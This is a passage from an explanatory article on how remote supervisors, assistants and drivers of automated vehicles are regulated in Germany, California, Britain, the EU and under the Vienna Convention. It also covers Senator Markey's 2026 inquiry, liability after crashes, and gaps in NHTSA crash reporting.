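The supervisor can also order a stop. Under the law the German Bundestag adopted in 2021, the vehicle then stops in the safest place possible, which suits a faulty car in fast traffic. California instead requires a command that stops the vehicle in its current path, which is useful when a car is about to drive over a fire hose.

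A later regulation, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, sets separate duties for the manufacturer, the supervisor and the keeper, who is usually the vehicle's owner or operating company.

#### Remote driving and Vay

The 2021 law covers vehicles that drive themselves. Vay, a company from Berlin, rents out cars that do not need an ADS, because a person drives them throughout. When a customer orders a car, a remote driver brings it to them empty. The customer then drives it, and a remote driver can take it away afterwards. Vay began offering this service commercially in Las Vegas in 2024.

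Germany grants remotely driven motor vehicles exceptions from ordinary traffic rules under the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), usually shortened to StVFernLV. The regulation took effect on December 1, 2025, as a five-year trial with one approval system for the whole country, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

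The driver is easier to identify in remote driving than in a robotaxi, but blaming that person is not necessarily fairer. GDV, the German insurers' association, criticised the draft regulation for describing the operator's workstation in very general terms and wanted it to name existing ergonomic standards as a minimum. Otherwise, GDV warned, remote drivers could end up responsible for the consequences of a badly designed interface. The concern is reasonable, because heavy video compression can make a distant cyclist hard to see, and the driver does not choose the video quality.

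### Britain, Europe and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter test for whether a vehicle is driving itself. The vehicle's own equipment must control it, and nobody may be monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A car would fail this test if a remote operator were watching it, ready to brake at any moment, even if the operator never touched a control. This stops a company from calling a car self-driving while relying on a person to keep stepping in. It could also discourage companies from having someone watch a car through a difficult junction, even though doing so might make the car safer.

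The Act divides responsibility between two roles, which one company can hold together. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This duty is broader than remote assistance in Waymo's sense, because it includes noticing a problem even if the car never sends a request. The British government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to license pilot passenger services earlier.

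This scheme does not cover remote driving, because a person controls the vehicle. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended banning remote driving from abroad until international agreements made it possible to enforce the law there. It also thought a remote driver should not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

The European Union's technical rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, provide for a "remote intervention operator" but forbid that person to drive, so the automated driving system must keep performing the driving task. National governments still decide whether and how such vehicles may use their roads. They also regulate remote driving, so Germany could write its own rules for Vay.

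The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats an automated driving system (ADS) as meeting that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical and national rules. The amendment applies only in countries that have such rules, so a remote assistant could lawfully help a car up to a border but have no authority to help it on the other side.

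### Senator Markey's inquiry

The United States has no federal rules of this kind. According to Bernard Soriano of the California DMV, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, while the states oversee licensing, insurance and how vehicles operate. A Waymo agent can answer requests from several states with different traffic laws in one shift.

Senator Edward Markey began an inquiry into this work on February 3, 2026, by sending 14 questions to each of seven companies. He asked how often staff intervened, where they worked and what qualifications they had, as well as about delays and cybersecurity. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of its remote staff worked abroad. The companies received follow-up questions through March.

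Senator Edward J. Markey published the findings on March 31. The main ones were that intervention figures were missing, delays varied, and Waymo was the only company with overseas staff or a substantial share of assistants without an American driving licence. His office concluded that the companies followed "a patchwork of safety practices". It also accepted that driverless cars need stricter rules on remote assistance than cars with a safety driver on board.

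On the same day, the senator asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the industry's remote operations. He also announced a bill, then in preparation. It would set standards for where staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable, and would require companies to report on their remote operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)).

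The reporting requirement is the best supported of these proposals. Without counts of requests, wrong answers and delays, Congress would have little basis for choosing a latency limit.

### Staff abroad and foreign licences

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. Motional also has a few agents without an American licence, but only because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

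The senator's office objects to remote assistance from abroad for several reasons. Road rules differ between countries, and a licence shows that someone has passed a test on them. Distance adds delay. A centre abroad may be subject to foreign cybersecurity and data protection laws instead of American ones. Waymo relies on its own training and testing, and on the automated driving system, which controls the car and can reject advice. It also keeps its most difficult work for its American Event Response Team.

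California's DMV agrees with Waymo on licences and told the Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid. A tourist from Manila can already rent a car in San Francisco and drive it on a Philippine licence, so it would be odd to forbid the same person to tell a stopped driverless car which lane is closed.

An American licence is also imperfect evidence that someone is qualified for this job. It shows that they can control a car and knew one state's rules when they took the test, often many years ago. The Michigan agent in the Austin case probably held one. A short exam on school buses, hand signals and roadworks in each city Waymo serves would test the relevant knowledge better, wherever the agent lived.

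The strongest argument for requiring a domestic licence is that it gives the authorities a driving record to check and a licence they can revoke. California says its permits for remote drivers are meant to improve oversight of driving records, and the DMV can probably learn much less about a driver in Manila than one in Los Angeles. Investigators may also find it harder to interview someone abroad, though they can still require an American company to hand over recordings and logs.

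These concerns matter more for remote driving than for remote advice, because a remote driver has to react despite the delay on the link, and a mistake can hurt someone before the car's software intervenes. California would therefore have good reason to treat the two jobs differently on these points. SFMTA asked whether remote drivers could work overseas under the new rules, and whether they would speak English well enough to deal with first responders. The DMV's answer on foreign licences suggests that they could work abroad.

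For advice, the argument will stay open until Waymo publishes error rates for each centre.

### Who pays after a crash

An injured person can usually find someone to sue more easily than these definitions suggest. An American employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the service, so a victim may not need to prove whether the agent or the software was at fault. That question matters more when one company builds the system, another owns the vehicles and a contractor supplies the remote staff, because each can blame the others.

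German law makes it simpler for the victim to claim compensation, because the vehicle's keeper is liable even without being at fault. A driver can avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault. A research paper for the Bundestag (2026) identifies the technical supervisor as a new party that can be held liable and describes a shift in liability towards the manufacturer. The keeper must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

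Two American cases suggest how blame might fall on a person who supervises or shares control with an automated system, though in both cases that person was in the driving seat. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver who had been using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, and 33% to Tesla.

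A remote driver could be in a position like Vasquez's, as the only identifiable person whose job was to prevent the crash. Prosecuting a remote assistant would be harder. The assistant has no brake and may have seen the scene for only a few seconds. A court would have to decide whether a wrong answer was a crime or the kind of mistake the company should have expected.

### What the crash forms record

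Any of these claims would depend on knowing what the remote operator did. NHTSA's crash form has one field for the type of driver or operator, which includes "Remote" as an option, and another for whether the ADS was engaged. The company describes the crash in its own words and can ask NHTSA to keep that description confidential.

The form has no separate place for advice from a remote agent. If a car crashes five seconds after an agent approves its path, the company can correctly report that the car had no remote driver. The agent's part appears in the report only if the company mentions it in the description. Even remote driving can be left out, as when Tesla did not mark the remote option for two crashes in Austin.

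California now requires crash reports for commercial services as well as tests, in the same format as NHTSA's, so its reports will have the same gap. It will keep that format even if the federal requirement ends. NHTSA could fix both sets of reports by asking whether a request for remote help was open when the crash happened, what the last remote input was, how many seconds before the crash it reached the vehicle, and whether the vehicle followed it. Companies already log their remote sessions, so answering would take little extra work.
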